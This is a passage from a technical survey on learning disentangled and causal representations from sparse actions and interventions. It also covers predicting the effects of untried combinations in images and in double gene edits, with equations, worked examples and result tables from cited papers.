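At the minimum, an action always changes the code by the same amount, whatever the scene looked like before. With as many independent actions as factors, the code must then be a linear mixture of the factors plus a constant, $\hat z = Az + c$. A wavy function that repeats with every push would also fit, so the proof needs a technical condition to exclude it. An action $\delta$ then changes the code by $A\delta$. If the action moves only the cup, $A\delta$ is a multiple of one column of $A$. If each guess can have only one nonzero entry, each column of $A$ therefore has only one too, and every latent is a rescaled copy of a single factor. The rotated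 code fails because its columns, (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), each have two nonzero entries.

Learning the factors doesn't require knowing which factor an action changes or by how much. The factors may have any continuous distribution, whereas earlier theory on pairs of pictures assumed that the factors were independent. But the theory assumes that different factor values give different pictures and that the number of factors is known. Every scene must also undergo the same set of actions, although one action per scene is enough if similar scenes undergo different actions.

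When each action moves a group of factors and the groups don't overlap, the method separates the groups but leaves the factors within each one linearly mixed. If the groups overlap, it can also separate factors within a group. For example, some actions might push a ball diagonally, which changes its coordinates $x_1$ and $y_1$, while others shift two balls sideways together, which changes $x_1$ and $x_2$. The diagonal pushes allow a latent to mix $x_1$ with $y_1$, and the sideways shifts allow the same latent to mix $x_1$ with $x_2$. Only $x_1$ is in both groups, so the latent must depend on $x_1$ alone. The learner has to know which actions affect the same group, but not which factors are in it.

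Ahuja and colleagues scored their codes with the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). This is the average absolute correlation between latents and factors, with each latent paired with a different factor so that the average is as high as possible. A perfect code scores 1, but a bad code can score well above 0. For example, a code that rotates two independent factors of equal variance by 45 degrees scores 0.71.

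In numerical tests with 20 factors, the method scored 0.99 when every example underwent all 20 single-factor actions. With one random action per example, the score fell to 0.88 or 0.82, depending on how the factors were distributed. Ahuja and colleagues also rendered pictures of coloured balls with one action per picture. In the table, "neighbouring pairs" means actions changed two adjacent entries in the list of coordinates, while "all pairs" means they could change any two.

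| Balls | One coordinate at a time | Neighbouring pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.994 | 0.710 | 0.864 |
| 3 | 0.981 | 0.817 | 0.912 |
| 4 | 0.975 | 0.866 | 0.934 |

In theory, overlapping pairs like these are enough to recover every coordinate. To see what went wrong, Ahuja and colleagues moved one of $n$ balls by a distance $c$ and kept the others still. The predicted position of the moved ball shifted by only about $c/2$, and those of the others each shifted by about $c/(2(n-1))$ in the opposite direction. Such an encoder has lost the balls' average position. If the positions are independent, its predictions correlate with the true ones at $\sqrt{(n-1)/n}$, which is 0.71, 0.82 and 0.87 for two, three and four balls. These values almost exactly match the scores for neighbouring pairs. The theorem rules out such a code, but training can get stuck there because the gradient of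 the loss is zero.

### Sparse changes in ordinary video

Klindt and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding*, applied a similar idea to video in which no agent acts. They found that objects in natural videos usually change only a little between frames, with occasional large jumps. Their model, SlowVAE, is a VAE in which the prior for each latent is centred on that latent's value in the previous frame:

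$$p(z^t \mid z^{t-1}) = \prod_i \frac{\lambda}{2}\, e^{-\lambda |z_i^t - z_i^{t-1}|}.$$

This is a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. Its negative logarithm grows by $\lambda$ for each unit of absolute change, so the change (1, 0) adds $\lambda$ to the loss and (0.71, 0.71) adds $1.41\lambda$. With a Gaussian prior, both changes would add the same amount.

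Ahuja and colleagues describe this as a soft form of sparsity. No latent has to stay exactly constant, and the method needs no data on interventions. Its guarantee depends on the factors changing independently. A robot that knocks a ball away breaks this assumption, because the ball's movement depends on the robot's.

### Mechanism sparsity

When everything in a scene moves between two frames, the changes are not sparse, but an action may still directly influence only one object, such as a robot steered by remote control. In *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity*, Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2026) look for sparsity in these influences instead of in the changes between frames. Their work extends a 2022 conference paper that covered a narrower class of distributions.

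The input is a sequence of observations and the actions taken between them. The model learns a decoder, a rule for how the latents evolve, and a graph of influences. An arrow from an action to a latent means the action influences the latent's next value, and arrows between latents show which past values influence it. The model must fit the data with no more arrows than the true graph has.

A short calculation shows why mixing factors tends to add arrows. Let $h_{i\ell}$ be the mixed derivative of the log-probability of the next state with respect to factor $i$ and action $\ell$. It is zero if the action doesn't influence the factor. For the learned latents $\hat z_j$, the chain rule gives

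$$\hat h_{j\ell} = \sum_i \frac{\partial z_i}{\partial \hat z_j}\, h_{i\ell}.$$

Suppose an action affects only the cup, so its values of $h$ are $(h_1, 0)$. In the rotated code, $z_1 = (u_1 + u_2)/\sqrt{2}$, so the values become $(0.71h_1, 0.71h_1)$ and the code needs two arrows instead of the one needed in the true code.

For the proof to work, the influences must vary enough that the terms in such sums can't cancel systematically. Lachapelle and colleagues call this sufficient influence. A simple case without it shows how sparsity can mislead. Suppose that two factors evolve as

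$$z_1^t = 0.5z_1^{t-1} + 0.3z_2^{t-1}, \qquad z_2^t = 0.3z_1^{t-1} + 0.5z_2^{t-1},$$

plus independent Gaussian noise of equal variance. Each factor depends on both past values, which makes four arrows. In the rotated code, $u_1^t = 0.2u_1^{t-1}$ and $u_2^t = 0.8u_2^{t-1}$, again plus independent noise, so two arrows are enough. The sparser graph belongs to the wrong code. The assumption excludes this case because the mixed derivatives are the same in every state.

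With sufficient influence, the graph determines which factors can remain mixed. Changing latent $j$ may change true factor $i$ only if every action that influences factor $i$ also influences factor $j$. For example, suppose a scene contains a tree, a robot and a ball, and the only action steers the robot. Based on the action arrows alone, the robot's position depends on a single latent, while the tree and the ball may depend on all three.

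The graph of actions guarantees full disentanglement if, for each factor $i$,

$$\bigcap_{\ell \text{ influences } i} \{\text{factors that action } \ell \text{ influences}\} = \{i\}.$$

Actions can single out each factor together even if no action influences only one. For example, suppose action A influences factors 1 and 2, action B influences factors 1 and 3, and action C influences factors 2 and 3. Then A and B have only factor 1 in common, A and C only factor 2, and B and C only factor 3.

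Dependencies over time can also help separate the factors, even without any actions. This works if every factor depends on its own past and no two factors influence each other in both directions. The tree, robot and ball meet this condition if the robot can push the ball but the ball doesn't affect the robot. If the robot also follows the ball, the two influence each other, and the theory guarantees only that they can be separated from the tree, not from each other.

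The theory assumes a perfect fit, a known number of continuous factors and a decoder that maps different factor values to different observations. It also assumes that factors influence one another only from one time step to the next. This assumption can fail with a slow camera, because the robot may hit the ball and the ball may roll away between two frames.

Lachapelle and colleagues tested the method on ten factors that they passed through a random neural network, not on images. Their model was a VAE with a cap on the expected number of arrows. In one experiment, they drew each possible arrow from an action to a factor with a fixed probability and set the cap to the true number of arrows:

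| Probability of each arrow | MCC without a cap | MCC with a cap |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| 40% | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| 60% | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| 90% | 0.63 | 0.60 |

The method did not work well with very few or very many arrows from actions to factors. With ten actions and a 10% chance for each arrow, about 35% of the factors have no action influencing them. At 90%, most actions influence nearly every factor, so few factors have a distinctive pattern. In practice, the true number of arrows would also be unknown. Lachapelle and colleagues tried choosing the cap on arrows without labels, which gave reasonable but not always optimal results.

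They also tested data that violated the sufficient influence assumption. The cap still raised the MCC from 0.62 to 0.86 for sparse actions, but did not improve it for sparse dependencies over time. On those data, SlowVAE scored 0.59 with a setting chosen without labels and 0.71 with the best setting. This test is unfavourable to SlowVAE because the factors influenced one another.

### Influences that switch on and off

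A robot arm can open a drawer or move a cup, depending on where the arm is. A fixed graph would need arrows from the arm's movements to every object within its reach, although each movement affects only one or two of them.

*BISCUIT* (Lippe and colleagues, 2023) deals with this by giving every factor an on–off switch. Its central assumption, as Lachapelle and colleagues describe it, is that a deterministic binary variable mediates the action's effect on each factor. For example, a drawer follows one rule of motion when the arm touches it and another when it doesn't. BISCUIT learns the factors and their switches together from observations and actions, without labels for which objects the arm touched. It is guaranteed to recover the factors only if their switching patterns differ, because the switches can't distinguish two objects that the arm always touches together. Lippe and colleagues reported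 that BISCUIT recovered the factors accurately on three datasets inspired by robotics.

Baumgartner, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Dynamical Systems*, developed a theory for influences that depend on a system's state. They recover the system's fixed parameters, such as masses and spring strengths, from recorded trajectories of its state, so their results don't show that the method could find factors in images.

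One test system is a particle attached to a spring. Separate damping forces slow its horizontal and vertical motion, and the spring goes slack near the centre. If we ignore the slack region, both the horizontal damping and the spring affect the horizontal motion, so nothing in the graph prevents the latent for damping from also encoding the spring's strength. In the slack region, only the damping affects the horizontal motion. The same latents have to describe the motion in both regions, so the slack region determines the latent for damping and the taut region determines the latent for the spring.

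In general, let $\mathcal G_l$ be the graph of influences in region $l$. Baumgartner and colleagues proved that the parameters can be recovered if, for each parameter $i$,

$$\bigcap_l \; \bigcap_{s \text{ influenced by } i \text{ in } \mathcal G_l} \{\text{parameters that influence } s \text{ in } \mathcal G_l\} = \{i\},$$

where $s$ is a part of the system's state. Every additional region can only shrink the set on the left. A parameter that one region isolates is therefore recoverable everywhere, provided that trajectories can cross between the regions. The theorem also requires a perfect fit, enough variation in the influences, and a learned graph with no more arrows than the true one.

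Their model encodes a whole trajectory into latent parameters, then predicts the trajectory from those parameters and the starting state. Its decoder is a transformer whose attention connections can switch on and off depending on the state. Training minimises the number of open paths between inputs and outputs while keeping the other losses, including the reconstruction error, below a set level.

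Baumgartner and colleagues tested the models on four simulated systems, with eight random seeds each. A model with one fixed graph recovered the parameters in the two systems where a fixed graph is enough in theory, but not in the other two, the particle with the slack spring and a set of colliding balls. The model with changing connections had high MCC scores in all four. An ordinary transformer also did well on the colliding balls, so explicit sparsity wasn't always necessary. All the models reconstructed the trajectories about equally well, so comparing their reconstruction errors would not have shown which ones had found the true parameters.

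### Recovering a block from weaker interventions

Much of the theory on interventions requires each one to target a single factor and cut it off from its usual causes. Some theorems also need a matched pair of interventions on every factor. Few real actions meet these requirements. Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) drop them all in *Block Disentanglement in CRL* (CRL is causal representation learning, the study of how to recover factors that influence one another). They recover only the active block, which contains all the factors that at least one intervention targets, and do not try to separate the factors within it.

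Their method compares the distribution of the data under each intervention with the ordinary distribution. If $q^{(k)}$ and $p$ are the two densities of the factors, the comparison is

$$d^{(k)}(z) = \nabla_z \log q^{(k)}(z) - \nabla_z \log p(z).$$

An entry of this vector can be nonzero only if its factor is a target of intervention $k$ or a direct cause of a target. The theorem therefore requires every direct cause of an active factor to be active too, so that all nonzero entries stay inside the block. The vectors from the different interventions must also together span the block, which takes at least as many interventions as the block has factors.

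Under these conditions, if an autoencoder reconstructs the data perfectly and confines all the differences to as many latents as there are active factors, those latents contain the whole active block and nothing else. The proof also assumes independent samples and a known total number of factors.

Acartürk and colleagues tested two versions of the method on rendered pictures of a simulated robot arm with six joints. In the first test, they created the clean, paired interventions that the older theory requires and tried to recover each joint angle separately. The typical error ranged from about 7 to 27 degrees, depending on the joint. They call this comparable to a supervised model trained on about 6,500 labelled poses, which is fair for three joints, but the mean squared error for the other three was roughly 30% to 60% higher than the supervised model's. When trained on all the labels, the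 supervised model was far more accurate on every joint. The new method used no labels in training, though the evaluation used 1,000 labelled examples to put the latents on the right scale.

The second test used continuous videos, in which the arm moved towards goals that mainly displaced one joint. This broke several assumptions of the block theorem. Successive frames were not independent, the other joints moved as well, and the code had more latents than the arm has joints. The model had a designated set of latents for the active block and a penalty on differences outside that set. With a code of 32 latents, $R^2$ for predicting the active joint angles was as follows:

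| Latents used for the prediction | Without the block penalty | With the block penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Designated block | 0.23 | 0.61 |
| Whole code | 0.77 | 0.67 |

The penalty gathered most of the available information into the designated latents, but the code as a whole lost some. The score of 0.23 without the penalty is unsurprising, because nothing in training then favored storing joint angles in those latents. The test measured whether the designated latents contained information about the joints, not whether they separated the joints from one another.

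### How few environments can be enough

Collecting data under many interventions is expensive. In causal representation learning, the data collected under one set of conditions are called an environment. If each environment has an intervention on a single factor, the number of environments must grow in proportion to the number of factors $d$. Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026) proved in *Beyond identifiability* that a number growing only with $\log d$ can be enough when interventions target many factors at once, even if the learner doesn't know the targets.

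Their model is linear. The observation is $X = BZ$, where $B$ is an unknown matrix and $Z$ holds the factors, and the factors influence one another through a linear model:

$$Z = A^\top Z + \nu.$$

The entries of the noise $\nu$ are independent and need not be Gaussian. The observation has no noise of its own. An intervention holds its target factors constant while the others vary.

Four such environments can be enough for six factors:

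| Factor | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | Environment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | frozen | frozen | varies | varies |
| B | frozen | varies | frozen | varies |
| C | frozen | varies | varies | frozen |
| D | varies | frozen | frozen | varies |
| E | varies | frozen | varies | frozen |
| F | varies | varies | frozen | frozen |

Each factor moves the observation along its own direction, a column of $B$. In environment 3, the data span the directions of A, C and E, and in environment 4 those of A, B and D. Only A's direction is common to both, which gives us its column of $B$. We can find the other columns in the same way and then use $B$ to calculate the factors from the observations.

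Lee and colleagues first have to work out which factors were frozen in each environment, which they do by counting the dimensions that different sets of environments share. To recover how the factors influence one another, they also need intervention-free data at two noise levels, and the ratio of the two noise variances must be different for every factor.

The number of factors that such a design can handle grows quickly with the number of environments. Six environments are enough for 20 factors and ten for 252, if each factor is frozen in a different half of the environments. Lee and colleagues require that for any two factors, some environment freezes the first but not the second, and another does the reverse. Mechanism sparsity places the same condition on the targets of actions, although its theorem also requires sufficient influence. The factors in these designs can be separated because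 no factor's pattern of interventions contains another's, even though each intervention freezes half of the factors and so is not a sparse interaction.

Lee and colleagues also proved how accurate the estimates are with a finite amount of data. Let $n$ be the total number of samples, $p$ the number of observed variables and $r$ the largest number of factors that vary under any intervention. If the problem is well conditioned, which requires among other things that the columns of $B$ are not too similar, then with high probability the error in $B$ satisfies

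$$\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\,\|\hat B - BD\|_F \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{\frac{r\log(pn)}{n}},$$

where $D$ rescales the columns. Halving this bound takes roughly four times as many samples. An earlier bound, for interventions on single factors, shrinks only as $n^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many.

Recovering the graph of influences is harder. The weakest influence must be at least on the order of $\sqrt{d^2\log(pn)/n}$, so detecting an influence of the same strength among twice as many factors takes about four times as many samples. The symbol $\lesssim$ leaves out a constant factor, so these bounds describe how the amount of data must grow but not how much a particular experiment needs. The main text reports no experiments, and the result doesn't cover images because they depend nonlinearly on their factors.

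### A test on a physical apparatus

Almost all the evidence in this section comes from simulations or mathematical proofs. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, built an optical experiment to test causal representation learning methods on real measurements. They controlled the inputs to the apparatus, which were the true factors, so they could compare the learned latents with known values. They designed the apparatus to satisfy the field's core assumptions and tested methods that represent different approaches, but none of these methods recovered the factors.

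To find out why, they replaced the real measurements with a simpler synthetic version. Most of the methods failed on this too, so the complexity of real data can't be the whole explanation. Some methods also depended heavily on common assumptions about how factors produce observations that the real data did not satisfy. A proof that the factors are identifiable does not help if training fails to find the right solution, which also happened in a much simpler setting when the encoder lost the average position of the balls.

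## Predicting combined interventions from few examples

The methods in the previous section recover factors from actions that each change a few of them. Recovering the factors is not enough to predict what happens when two actions are combined for the first time. For example, opening a bathroom tap and putting in the plug are each harmless, but together they flood the room.

Nobody can test every combination. Ten factors with ten values each have $10^{10}$, or 10 billion, combinations. A cheap alternative picks one combination as an anchor and changes one factor at a time, which takes only $1 + 10 \times 9 = 91$ examples. If each factor adds a fixed amount to the outcome, whatever the others are, these 91 determine all the rest. Let $f_0$ be the outcome at the anchor and $f_i$ the outcome when only factor $i$ changes. If all ten factors change, the outcome is

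$$f_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{10}(f_i - f_0) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} f_i - 9f_0.$$

Fewer than 91 examples would not be enough, because there are 91 unknowns: the anchor's outcome and nine differences for each factor.

Small errors add up, however. If every measurement has an independent error of typical size $\sigma$, the error in the prediction above is $\sigma\sqrt{10 + 81}$, or about $9.5\sigma$. Most of it comes from the anchor, which the formula uses nine times. Measuring the anchor very precisely reduces the error to about $3.2\sigma$. With two changes instead of ten, the error is about $1.7\sigma$ even if the anchor is measured no more precisely than the rest.

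### Adding scores instead of pixels

The additive decoders discussed earlier apply this sum to pixel brightness, which doesn't work for the shape and position of a single object. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) applies it to scores that measure how well a picture fits each factor value. The method uses these scores to name the factor values in a picture, not to draw it.

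Their running example has two factors, the kind of bird (waterbird or landbird) and the background (water or land). Each value has an energy, a function of the picture that is low when the picture fits that value. The probability of a picture $x$ given the factor values $z = (z_1, \ldots, z_m)$ is

$$p(x|z) = \frac{1}{Z(z)}\exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{m} E_i(x, z_i)\right),$$

where $Z(z)$ makes the probabilities of all pictures add up to 1. A picture is probable only if it fits every value, so the sum works like the word "and". The energies can be almost any functions of the picture. A detector for squares and a detector for things on the right may therefore look at the same pixels.

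Suppose no training picture shows a waterbird on land. Taking logarithms turns the formula into a sum, so the missing case follows from the other three:

$$\log p(x|\text{waterbird, land}) = \log p(x|\text{waterbird, water}) + \log p(x|\text{landbird, land}) - \log p(x|\text{landbird, water}) + \text{constant}.$$

Mahajan and colleagues illustrate this with four round clouds of points centred on (1, 1), (−1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, −1), each with a standard deviation of 1. The last cloud is missing from training. A cloud's log-density depends only on the squared distance from its centre. At (−1, −1), the squared distances from the three known centres are 8, 4 and 4, and the rule gives $4 + 4 - 8 = 0$. The result is above zero at every other point, so the missing cloud must be centred on (−1, −1).

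In this example, the missing centre is only two standard deviations from its nearest neighbours, so some training points fall around it. If the centres were five times as far apart, practically none would. The theorem would still hold, because it assumes that the classifier is exactly right for every possible input. But a trained classifier would have to extrapolate its scores into a region without data. Pictures of squares on the right may fall in such a region when all the training pictures of squares are on the left.

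### Correcting the classifier at test time

Learning the full distribution of pictures is difficult because $Z(z)$ is usually impossible to compute. The method, compositional risk minimisation (CRM), avoids this by training a classifier that gives each combination in the training set the score

$$-\sum_i E_i(x, z_i) + \log p(z) - B(z).$$

Here $p(z)$ is the share of training pictures with that combination, and $B(z)$ is a learned offset that replaces $\log Z(z)$. An ordinary classifier trained on the same data would learn to give waterbirds on land a probability of zero. CRM can compute their energy from the separate terms for "waterbird" and "land", but training never fitted an offset for them.

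The correction estimates the offset from the training pictures alone:

$$B^*(z) = \log\left(\text{average over training pictures } x \text{ of } \frac{\exp\left(-\sum_i E_i(x,z_i)\right)}{D(x)}\right),$$

where $D(x)$ is the sum of the exponentials of the classifier's scores for all the training combinations. If these scores are right, $D(x)$ is proportional to how common pictures like $x$ are in the training set. Dividing by it compensates for the uneven way the training set covers the possible pictures. What remains is the sum over all pictures that defines $Z(z)$, up to a factor that is the same for every combination. This also works best when the missing combination resembles some of the training pictures, since otherwise a few unusual pictures dominate the average.

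At test time, CRM gives every combination, including the untried ones, the same prior probability unless better information is available. To identify the bird, it adds up each bird type's probabilities across both backgrounds.

### Gaps and random samples

Some training sets don't determine the scores for untried combinations, however many pictures they contain. With two factors, the training combinations have to be linked by shared values. Suppose the training set contains red hearts, red squares and blue squares. Red squares share a colour with red hearts and a shape with blue squares, so the scores for blue hearts can be worked out from these three combinations. If the only other pictures are of green ovals, which share no colour or shape with the rest, the scores for green hearts can't be worked out. Mahajan and colleagues proved that in such cases some additive models fit the training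 data perfectly but are wrong about the untried combination. When every digit has its own colour, as in one experiment by Uselis and colleagues, no two training combinations share a value, so the additive assumption can't help.

The 91 examples of the anchor design are all linked through the anchor. Random samples need to be larger, because some draws add nothing new, and this happens more often as the remaining gaps shrink. For $m$ factors with $d$ values each, Mahajan and colleagues proved that about

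$$2cd(m + 1 + \ln d)$$

random draws determine every combination with a probability of at least $1 - 1/c$. With ten factors and ten values, about 2,660 draws are enough with a probability of at least 90%. This is still only one in four million combinations, and the bound is probably loose, because it relies on a very general inequality.

They also generated data that satisfied the additive assumption, with two factors of 10 to 50 values each. Accuracy was good once the training data covered about 20% of the combinations. The theoretical minimum is $2d - 1$ combinations, which is 19% of the total for 10 values but only 4% for 50. In the larger cases, the classifier therefore needed far more combinations than this minimum.

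### Tests on photographs

The tests on real images were much less sparse. For most datasets, Mahajan and colleagues removed one combination at a time from the training data, trained on the rest and tested on all of them. NICO++, a set of objects in different settings, was the exception, with 23 of its 360 combinations missing at once. The models started from pretrained networks and had labels for both factors. The table gives the accuracy on the worst combination, in percent, averaged over the choice of missing combination where there was more than one:

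| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 43.0 | 39.0 | 60.5 | 35.3 |
| Best of three methods for uneven groups | 75.5 | 67.8 | 68.2 | 36.7 |
| CRM without the corrected offset | 55.7 | 58.9 | 58.7 | 31.0 |
| CRM | 78.7 | 81.8 | 73.4 | 40.3 |

The corrected offset accounts for much of the improvement. CRM's lead is large on CelebA, where the model predicts whether a person has blond hair, and gender is the second factor. On NICO++, the lead is within the variation between runs.

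A harder version of CelebA added glasses, hats and earrings to the factors, making 32 combinations. Ordinary training got 94.8% of the test pictures right on average but only 0.9% for the worst combination. CRM averaged 91.0% and got 63.2% right for the worst combination, compared with 34.3% for the best other method. The other methods treated the four factors besides hair colour as a single factor with 16 values, so they couldn't reuse what they had learned about glasses alone. The comparison supports splitting the score by factor, but it doesn't show how much CRM's other steps contributed.

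### A few examples of the rare combinations

A model may ignore the combinations that matter even when its training set contains a few examples of them. *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift* (Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025) shows this with points arranged like the blades of a windmill. A binary factor $A$ determines the blade, and another, $B$, determines the distance from the centre. In the ordinary data, $B$ always equals $A$. An intervention sets $B$ by a coin toss, independently of $A$.

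Of the 40,000 training points, 400 came from interventions, and $A$ and $B$ should have differed in about 200 of those. The network had a separate representation for each factor. It predicted $A$ correctly for 99.97% of ordinary test points but only 58.56% of points with interventions. Always guessing the more common value of $A$ would have scored about 60%. The network had mostly used $B$ to predict $A$, because the distance from the centre is easy to read and the bent boundary between the blades is hard to learn.

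Giving the interventional points as much weight as the ordinary ones raised accuracy on interventions to 68.65% and lowered it on ordinary points to 93.24%. It also reduced the dependence between the two representations under intervention from 0.79 to 0.54, where 0 means independent. Sreekumar and Boddeti therefore added a penalty on this dependence to the training loss. They report better accuracy under intervention than with standard training, on synthetic data and on real images and text. For linear models, they proved that enforcing independence lowers the error if interventions make up a large enough share of the data. The method requires labels and knowledge of which factor causes which, but not of the whole mechanism.

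### Actions on new objects

If an action has the same effect on every object, a model can learn it from doors and apply it to drawers. Alimisis and Diou (2025), in *Learning Robust Intervention Representations with Delta Embeddings*, represent an action by the change it causes in the code. If $\phi$ is the encoder and $x$ and $\tilde x$ are the pictures before and after the action, the delta embedding is

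$$\delta = \phi(\tilde x) - \phi(x).$$

A classifier must identify the action from this difference alone. The loss has two further terms. One brings the differences for the same action on different objects closer together, and the other penalises the sum of their absolute values to keep them sparse. For scenes with several objects, the model computes a difference for each patch of the picture and keeps the differences for the patches that changed most.

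Alimisis and Diou used Causal Triplet, a benchmark by Liu, Alahi and colleagues (2023) with pairs of pictures from simulated homes and real kitchens. The unseen combinations of action and object include opening a drawer when training showed only doors being opened and closed and drawers being closed. The table gives the share of actions named correctly. Each range covers the methods or pretrained encoders they compared.

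| Test | Earlier methods | Delta embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| One object, familiar pairs of action and object | 0.95–0.96 | 0.96–0.97 |
| One object, unseen pairs | 0.34–0.47 | 0.91–0.95 |
| One object of an unseen kind | 0.39–0.54 | 0.71–0.75 |
| Several objects, with an unseen kind acted on | 0.15–0.42 | 0.30–0.48 |
| Real kitchens, with an unseen kind acted on | 0.17–0.27 | 0.30–0.34 |

The gain on unseen pairs is very large, but it comes from scenes with a single object. In the real kitchens, two thirds of the answers were wrong. The sparsity penalty contributed little. On unseen kinds of object, removing it lowered accuracy from 0.75 to 0.73, while removing the term that pulls together the same action on different objects lowered accuracy to 0.68. Without either term, the model scored 0.67, compared with 0.47 for the baseline.

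In the simulated scenes, the learned vectors for opposite actions, such as opening and closing, pointed in exactly opposite directions, although nothing in training labelled the actions as opposites. This suggests that adding the "open" vector to the code of a closed drawer might give the code of an open one. The benchmark doesn't test this, because the model is always given the picture from after the action and only has to name what happened. Alimisis and Diou leave sequences of actions to future work. They also point out that a single vector per action can't represent effects that depend on context.

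### Generating untried combinations

In *Intervening to Learn and Compose Causally Disentangled Representations*, Markham, Hirsch and colleagues (2025) train a model on pictures of small red objects and big blue ones, then have it generate big red ones on request. This is harder than most earlier tests, in which a model reconstructed a picture of the unseen combination and so received the answer as input. Their model has to learn which part of its latent code controls size and which controls colour, and then generate the picture from that.

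Their context module sits in front of an existing decoder. It first turns random numbers into one independent source of variation $\varepsilon_j$ for each concept. A matrix then mixes these sources into the concepts, $c = A_0\varepsilon$, so size can influence colour, for example. Finally, a linear layer turns the concepts into the code that the decoder takes as input.

Each intervention has its own version of the matrix. When training pictures come from an intervention on colour, the module removes the influence of the other concepts on colour and learns new weights for colour's own source. The rest of the matrix stays the same in every setting, so all the data help to train it. The module can combine interventions on size and colour by making both changes to the matrix at once, even if no training picture came from both interventions together.

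Markham and colleagues withheld such double interventions from training, then measured a distance between the set of generated pictures and the set of real withheld ones. They report that the module can compose concepts this way on simulated and real images, and that fine-tuning can add it to a pretrained model. They also proved that intervening on each concept separately is enough to identify the concepts' distribution and their linear representations in the code, if the representations are linearly independent and different codes always give different pictures.

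That theorem doesn't guarantee that the decoder, which can be any network, will draw a big red object correctly. The decoders that Montero and colleagues trained on true factor values failed on such missing pairs.

### Double gene edits

Biologists face the same problem with genes. Humans have about 20,000 genes that code for proteins, which makes about 200 million pairs. Experiments can raise or lower the activity of chosen genes in thousands of cells at once, then count the RNA molecules from each gene in every cell. A genetic barcode shows which edits a cell received. Because the measurement destroys the cell, researchers can't measure the same cell before and after an edit, as they can with a picture of a cup. They can only compare groups of edited cells with groups of unedited ones.

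In *Exploring genetic interaction manifolds constructed from rich single-cell phenotypes*, Norman, Horlbeck and colleagues (2019) used this method to increase the activity of single genes and pairs of genes in a human leukaemia cell line. They chose many of the pairs because earlier experiments had shown that the two edits interacted strongly in their effect on cell growth. Their data became a standard test for predicting the effects of double edits.

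The simplest prediction adds the effects of the two single edits on a logarithmic scale. Suppose the activity of a third gene on this scale is 4 in unedited cells, 5 after edit A and 6 after edit B. The prediction for both edits together is $4 + 1 + 2 = 7$. If the measured value is 9, the edits reinforce each other, which biologists call synergy. If it is 6, one edit weakens or masks the effect of the other, which they call buffering.

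These departures can show that two genes are connected, which an additive result does not. For example, if two genes act through the same pathway, the second edit may add nothing once the first has switched the pathway on. Norman and colleagues found an unexpected synergy between the genes *CBL* and *CNN1*, which together pushed the cells towards becoming red blood cells. Single edits correspond to the data on the axes in the earlier example with the term $c\,a\,b$, so no number of them can reveal an interaction without further assumptions.

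### Sparse shifts in cells

One such assumption is that each edit changes only a few underlying processes. *Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling* (Lopez, Tagasovska and colleagues, 2023) presents a VAE in which each edit or drug shifts a small, unknown set of latents. On two large gene-editing datasets, models with this assumption did better at transfer learning than other current methods.

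Bereket and Karaletsos (2023) extended the idea to combinations in *Modelling Cellular Perturbations with the Sparse Additive Mechanism Shift Variational Autoencoder*, or SAMS-VAE. The code of a cell is

$$z = z_{\text{cell}} + \sum_{t} m_t \odot e_t,$$

where the sum covers the edits the cell received. The vector $e_t$ is the effect of edit $t$, and the mask $m_t$ sets most of its entries to zero. To predict a new pair, one adds the two masked effects and decodes the result. SAMS-VAE did better than comparable models in their tests, including one on combinations with little training data.

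The effects are additive in the code but not necessarily in the cell's gene activity, because the decoder is nonlinear. The model can therefore predict synergy or buffering for a pair that wasn't in its training data, but the sparse code doesn't guarantee that the prediction is right.

### Deep models and the additive baseline

In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) compared seven deep models with the additive prediction. Five were foundation models, which other groups had pretrained on large collections of cells. The data, from Norman and colleagues, covered 100 single edits and 124 pairs. In each of five random splits, the models trained on all the single edits and half the pairs, then predicted the other 62 pairs. Every deep model had a larger error on the 1,000 most active genes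 than the additive prediction, which used no double edits.

An average of this kind is a poor measure of how well a model predicts interactions. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found a clear interaction in 5,035 of the 124,000 values to predict (124 pairs times 1,000 genes), or about 4%. Suppose that 4% of the values differ from the sum by 1 unit and the rest equal it exactly. The additive prediction misses every interaction, so its mean squared error is 0.04. A second model predicts half of each difference but is off by 0.25 everywhere else. Its error is higher, at $0.04 \times 0.25 + 0.96 \times 0.0625 = 0.07$, although it is the only one of the two that detects interactions.

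Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also tested how well the deep models identified interactions. None did better than a baseline that always predicts no change from unedited cells. That baseline can count as predicting interactions because its prediction differs from the sum of the single-edit effects wherever those effects are large. The deep models mostly predicted buffering. They rarely predicted synergy, and were seldom right when they did.

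Other studies are more favourable to deep models. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* (Roohani, Huang and Leskovec, 2023) reported that GEARS, a model that uses known relationships between genes, was 40% more precise than existing approaches at predicting four types of interaction. GEARS was one of the seven models in the later comparison, so the two studies conflict on whether it is useful for interactions, though they used different baselines and definitions of success.

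Miller, Mejia and colleagues (2025) dispute the wider pessimism about these models in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*. They argue that common error measures barely distinguish good predictions from uninformative ones, because most genes hardly respond to most edits, and that deep models beat uninformative baselines on better measures. Their criticism of the measures fits the example above. But an uninformative baseline, such as the average over all edits, is easier to beat than the additive sum, which already includes the measured effects of both single edits. A model has to predict the interaction to beat that sum on a new pair.

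## Time series, audio, graphs and tables

Researchers could check predicted gene activity against measurements, but they could not check a model's latents this way because nobody has a list of the true factors inside a cell. Most data other than synthetic pictures has the same problem. Scores such as DCI require the true factors, which are available for synthetic pictures because the program that draws them supplies the factors behind each one.

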